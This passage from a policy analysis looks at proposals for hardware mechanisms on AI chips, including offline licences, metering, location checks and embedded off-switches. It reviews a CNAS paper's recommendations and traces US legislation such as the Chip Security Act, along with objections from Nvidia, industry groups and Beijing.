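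Before renewing a chip's licence, the regulator could ask who owns the chip, where it is and what it is used for, and require it to pass a location check. If an inspector found chips missing, the regulator would stop renewing their licences. The 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would have stopped working within a month of their last renewal, unless the smuggler kept deceiving the regulator or defeated the licensing mechanism.

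To stop owners from reusing a licence, Petrie would record the numbers of used licences in on-chip fuses that nobody can reset. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. Over five years, monthly licences would need about 60 entries and daily ones more than 1,800. A chip without enough secure memory could instead generate a request with a random number each time it starts, and accept only a licence that answers that request. Regulators could also demand signed proof that an owner has used old licences before they issue more, since a stockpile of unused licences would keep chips running after renewals stopped.

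### Metering and product differentiation

A licence that counts down needs a reliable meter. Modern AI chips already record arithmetic operations, energy use and traffic to memory and other chips. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them, and several clocks on one chip can be checked against each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests metering several quantities, partly because each gives different information. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, is a sign of distributed work.

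Metering could also be useful even if it couldn't stop a chip from running. A developer subject to a reporting rule could have its chips sign their totals inside a trusted execution environment, then show a regulator how much computation a training run used without handing over code or data. Each signature proves only how much work one chip did, so to check that every chip is included, the regulator would also need to know which chips the developer owns and how they connect.

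Identifying the type of work a chip is doing is harder than counting it. Ansari cites research in which software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and network use. The users in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested such software on deliberately disguised workloads.

Finally, "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" proposes robust product differentiation, a family of features that would separate chips of concern from ordinary ones. A gaming card with a tamper-resistant limit on its links to other cards would still run games well but would be a poor part for a training cluster. BIS could then leave even powerful gaming cards uncontrolled. The limit would address a real problem, because some buyers have connected large numbers of gaming cards for AI training in breach of Nvidia's terms. Like any bandwidth cap, though, it would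 not stop a card from running a model that fits in its own memory.

### Whether a licence is a kill switch

"Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" says that offline licensing does not imply a power to shut chips down at will. This is true in a narrow sense, since nobody sends a signal that turns the chip off, and an owner with a 30-day licence knows how long it will last. But Petrie presents the ability to halt chips in an emergency, by withholding new licences, as one of the scheme's benefits. In practice the licence is a delayed kill switch, with a shorter delay for shorter licences.

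The paper also suggests that issuing a licence could require several parties, including governments and companies, to agree. This protects against a stolen key or a corrupt official who hands out licences, but it does not protect the chip's owner from a shutdown. If all parties must sign, any one of them can stop the chip by refusing. Under the two-thirds rule that Petrie mentions as an example, more than a third of them would have to refuse. A scheme designed to prevent arbitrary shutdowns would let any one of several trusted parties renew a licence, but this would make the control easier to evade.

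Nvidia rejects such controls outright. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against them in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over an alleged back door in the H20, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia made the H20 for China to comply with US export controls, and the regulator alleged that someone could use the back door to disable the chip remotely, as CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reported.

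Reber argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit, and cites the Clipper chip as a warning. He rejects the comparison with "find my phone" because phone owners choose that feature and control it. He says a kill switch is more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) stresses that makers can patch software but not a flaw in the hardware.

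Some of this criticism does not apply to the CNAS proposal. Reber mainly objects to controls that are secret or work without the user's consent, whereas a licence could have published terms and a known expiry date. Petrie's first design is also firmware, which a chipmaker can patch. Nvidia's position has become less absolute since it announced that foreign neoclouds must run its tracking software, although that software reports on chips and does not disable them. The Chip Security Act makes a similar distinction by excluding kill switches.

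The objection about a single point of failure applies. Anyone who stole the signing key could license every chip that trusts it, and anyone who destroyed every copy of it could eventually stop those chips. Backups and shared control reduce these risks but don't eliminate them.

Keeping customers' trust is the harder problem. Beijing made its accusation against chips that, by Nvidia's account, had no kill switch. A chip that stopped working without a US-approved licence would give foreign buyers a strong reason to look for another supplier, which "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" wants hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) partly to prevent. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because importing countries would be giving chip-producing states power over their own infrastructure.

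### How close the mechanisms are to use

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rated their readiness in April 2026. The ratings below cover the ones closest to the CNAS proposals.

| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari | Meaning of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster limits through outside infrastructure | Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes |
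| Licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | As above |
| Cluster limits built into the chip | Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product |

Metering gets a low rating even though the counters already exist, because manufacturers designed them for debugging and users can access them through firmware. Bandwidth bottlenecking is rated lowest, which fits the doubts about whether a bandwidth cap would achieve much.

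Petrie was more optimistic about licences in April 2024. He thought a chipmaker could produce a firmware proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, with deployment possible within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 had the necessary security features, but didn't indicate how much secure memory was free. The two assessments are compatible, since Petrie accepted that firmware alone would not withstand physical attacks and hoped that such attacks would be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips. Chips already sold would get his version only if their owners installed the update. A lawful buyer might do so to keep a warranty or easy access to future exports, but a smuggler would have no reason to.

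*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a much tougher design for new chips. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread throughout the processor, each controlling a simple but essential function such as addition or routing data. Each block has no allowance when the chip powers on. It generates a random number and disables its function until it receives a signed licence matching that number. The licence grants an allowance, and the block disables the function again when the allowance runs out. Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", and chose it because nobody can reliably send an off signal to a hidden, disconnected chip.

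An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret to extract. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that such a small block has enough room for defences against voltage tampering and attackers who infer secrets from power use. Petrie acknowledges that a faulty block could stop a legitimate user's chip from working.

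Such a design would take years to reach the market, and longer to replace the chips already in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about on-chip mechanisms in general. It predicts that they will have irreparable flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of insecure chips.

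## The paper's recommendations and what governments did

Fist, Burga and Chilukuri recommend research funding, easier export terms and common standards to bring HEMs into use. Two years later, Congress is close to requiring the kind of check that they wanted the Commerce Department to encourage through export licences.

### What the authors asked for

The CNAS paper recommends funding research through existing programmes. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology, could support the earliest designs. The Microelectronics Commons, a Defense Department programme that helps move chip technology from laboratory to factory, could build prototypes. The National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private research consortium, would then support promising prototypes until companies could take them over. Natcast, the nonprofit that operated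 the centre, could run a "grand challenge" for secure HEMs, or smaller programmes for location verification and offline licensing. NIST would coordinate with industry and other funders. The paper also suggests paying outside researchers to find flaws in AI chips, and working with Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

Under the paper's plan, chipmakers would lead the work because they have the engineers and own the designs. Public money would fund research too risky for a company to fund alone, and that research would draw on what US intelligence agencies know about attacks on hardware. The paper sets no budget or deadline, so it is hard to say what would count as carrying out this recommendation. Part of the plan soon failed when the Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it was taking back up to $7.4 billion meant for Natcast, the body with the most specific job in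 the plan.

The second recommendation, conditional export licensing, is the most concrete. When the paper appeared, BIS presumed that it would approve licences to sell AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" suggests keeping that presumption for chips with secure location verification and presuming denial for chips without it. The paper calls this an incentive, but chipmakers would have to add the feature just to keep the terms they already had. More generally, the paper recommends that approved features protect a chip from new restrictions, which gives chipmakers a reason to add them only if they expect new restrictions.

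An endnote describes an alternative that would not depend on a threat. Under an advance market commitment, the government would promise to buy a certain number of HEM-equipped chips at a set price, or to subsidise their sale. Governments have used such commitments to encourage vaccine development, including for some COVID-19 vaccines.

Of the two example countries, the Emirates would be easier for BIS. They are more than 2,000 km from China, so a nearby landmark server could easily confirm that a chip there is not in China. Northern Vietnam is so close to the border that a chip that never left Vietnam could fail the test, and conditional licensing could then cut off buyers' supply of chips. BIS would probably need to accept inspections or other evidence in such places.

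The third recommendation is for NIST to collect existing security standards and find what is missing when chipmakers apply them to HEMs. This would help define what "secure" means in a licence condition, so BIS could require a stated level of protection instead of judging each company's design from scratch. NIST already publishes one such standard, FIPS 140-3, a federal standard that sets four increasing levels of security for processors that protect secrets. It covers physical security, software, and side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from signs such as power use. The Open Compute Project, an industry consortium, runs Caliptra, an open-source specification for hardware-level protection in chips.

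### Official interest before the paper

BIS had asked for ideas like these more than a year earlier, when it tightened its chip rules in October 2023. It requested proposals for hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", and said it could exempt chips with such hardware from the controls. The RAND paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, which introduced the term HEM three months later, seems to have been written in response to that request. Its subtitle mentions "technical solutions to exempt items" from two of the export categories for AI chips.

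In July 2024, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill for the Commerce Department. The accompanying report has a section about on-chip mechanisms for export control and directs the department to report on the feasibility of further steps. "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" cites both documents as evidence that officials were already open to such mechanisms.

### From incentive to requirement

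In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, described a bill that would direct regulators to require checks that exported chips were where their licences allowed, and to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Commerce Department would have six months to write the rules. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) quoted Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank. He said location checks would let BIS separate chips that smugglers had very probably not touched from chips that deserved investigation.

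Ten days later, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447 (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, introduced a Senate version the same month, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The bill included the location checks Foster had proposed but not his start-up lock.

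*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft that excludes consumer hardware and leaves more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, to a feasibility study. The draft also prohibits features that could disable a chip "without due process", which rules out an arbitrary kill switch but might allow a shutdown under a fair legal procedure.

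The White House gave location checks cautious support in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan asked federal agencies to look into using location checks, including ones that chips can already perform, to make sure that advanced AI chips are not in restricted countries, which is also the paper's aim. It did not commit anyone to making a rule.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Under the first version, the requirement would have taken effect 180 days after enactment. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the revised version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year to impose it. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure caused the change.

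How much time chipmakers need depends on what the Commerce Department asks for. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that systematic location tracking could take as little as six months to implement. James Petrie, who designed the licensing schemes discussed earlier, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. A major change to a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years, so even the longer deadline would be too short for a redesign.

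The list of acceptable methods matters more than the deadline. The first version required location tracking but didn't specify a technique. The March 2026 text requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits or inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the options as inspections, company attestations and pings. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so exporters might be able to comply without adding anything to a chip.

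This flexibility helps lawful owners who keep their machines offline, but it also allows some methods that smugglers already know how to beat. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or made at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a good objection, because the Malaysian smuggler passed an inspection before shipping his 2,400 chips to China. A written assurance from a shell company would be even less reliable than an audit. The department could avoid much of the problem by requiring pings wherever chips are online and surprise inspections elsewhere.

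Under the paper's conditional licensing scheme, a chip with a location check would be easier to export to a suspect country than one without. The act would make some form of check compulsory and leave any easing of licences to a separate decision. A mandate is the better way to get wide coverage, because chipmakers can't opt out if they think the reward is too small. But it does much less to address the paper's complaint that export controls burden harmless buyers.

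The act is most likely to become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the bill for 2027 (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

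Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not law. A late reversal is possible, since Nvidia lobbied with White House backing to remove another chip-export measure from the previous year's defence bill.

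### Objections from industry and Beijing

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, asked the House committee to reconsider the act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. In March 2026, the SIA called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

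Foster says Nvidia was more confident in private. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had reacted to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account. Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's launch of a location tool also makes Foster's account more believable.

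The SIA could still be partly right. Nvidia may be able to check its own recent chips, but a rule for every covered chip in every country would be much harder to meet. Nobody has publicly tested whether a determined smuggler could defeat the pings, or how often legally located chips near China's border would fail the check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the trade groups want proof at global scale before the act takes effect, but oppose the deployment that could provide it. Phasing in the requirement, starting with Nvidia's newer chips, would address both sides' concerns better than another general review.

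Both sides can cite "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain." It says that chipmakers could implement country-level location checks immediately, but also warns that rushed HEMs could force a choice between security and usability. The trade groups' call for a standards review resembles the paper's third recommendation, but the paper proposes standards to speed up adoption and does not make them a condition for starting.

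China's objections began soon after the bill appeared. According to Transformer, the tracking legislation probably contributed to the concerns that led China's regulator to question Nvidia in 2025. The timing fits, but the regulator alleged a back door, which neither the bill nor ping-based checks require. Chow reports that Beijing also denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains.

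Beijing would oppose any effective control, so its reaction is little help in judging whether the mechanism is a good one. The views of buyers and sellers in third countries are more informative. Richard Rudometkin is a vice-president at International Computer Concepts, an American hardware company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips. This is the bargain behind conditional licensing, although Martin does not report that BIS has offered it. One seller's opinion is limited evidence, but it suggests that location checks need not drive customers away if the customers get something in return.

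Nvidia has also changed its public position. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia will require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence, whose records are used in BIS audits, and a new chief compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The company now backs legislation on remote access to chips and says Congress and the administration should decide which chips can go to countries of concern.

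### Chips that China buys or rents

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, told Transformer in 2025 that the US government might not want to restrict China's access to chips for much longer. The approval of H200 sales that December partly confirmed this. A location check cannot help control an H200 that BIS has licensed for Shanghai, because the chip is allowed to be there. Officials would need to know who was using it and for what. Bandwidth limits or metering might help with how the chip is used, but the paper's examples of buyers for restricted chips are in Vietnam and the Emirates, not China.

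There was still a reason to smuggle chips after the approval. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained banned and were far better than anything China could make. In December 2026, Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed chips, Faisal reports. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure planned for the defence bill, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That ban would give location checks a clearer purpose than the administration's licensing policy did.

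Remote access is a bigger gap, because a chip in Malaysia still passes every location test when a Chinese company rents it. The paper's introduction lists the Remote Access Security Act, a 2024 bill to limit China's use of American cloud services, among the measures under discussion. Metering records how much work a chip does, which the paper suggests could help cloud companies and regulators notice large training runs, but it does not identify the customer.

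In November 2026, BIS issued rules meant to stop Chinese users from getting around chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rules include the new licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries. Rudometkin, who worried about "vilifying an entire region", told Martin that honest Malaysian customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance.

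This is close to the outcome the paper warned about, although better location data would have prevented only part of it. BIS said the five countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and it could use ping records to identify which of those countries, and which sites within them, posed that risk. To restrict only remote use by Chinese companies, BIS would also need reliable information about cloud customers.

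### How much the paper influenced events

The clearest documented link between the paper and the legislation is the Reuters report on Foster's plan, in which Fist, one of the paper's authors, helped explain location checks before the bill existed. The report doesn't mention the paper or show that Foster used it. Foster had his own knowledge of chip design, and told Reuters that he had already received enough outside input to begin detailed talks with chipmakers.

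The match between the paper's priorities and the bill's is weak evidence that the paper influenced the bill. Both put location checks first and leave more intrusive controls for later, and Foster's announcement came only five months after the paper. But his start-up lock is closer to the operating licence in "Secure, Governable Chips" than to anything the paper recommended that chipmakers do immediately. BIS and the Senate Appropriations Committee had also shown interest in such mechanisms before the paper came out, so lawmakers could have found the idea elsewhere.

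Most of the paper's technical ideas came from earlier work. Brass and Aarne at IAPS made the detailed case for ping-based checks and supplied the cost estimate that the paper repeats. Kulp and colleagues at RAND described the mechanisms for limiting clusters and licensing chips. "Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain" says in an endnote that its recommendations draw on "Secure, Governable Chips". It also cites studies from 2021 and 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies on using technology to enforce export controls. The paper's main contribution was a short version for policymakers that put location checks first.

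The paper's most detailed recommendation has had the least visible effect on the bill. Congress chose a requirement over easier licences, and the bill's current text would let inspections replace a mechanism on the chip. Nvidia's recent change of policy also has a more immediate explanation than any think-tank paper. The company announced it the day before Huang's congressional appearances began, after he had briefly lost his job over a scandal. The paper may have made location checks more familiar in Washington, but the public evidence does not show that it changed any decision by Congress, BIS or Nvidia.
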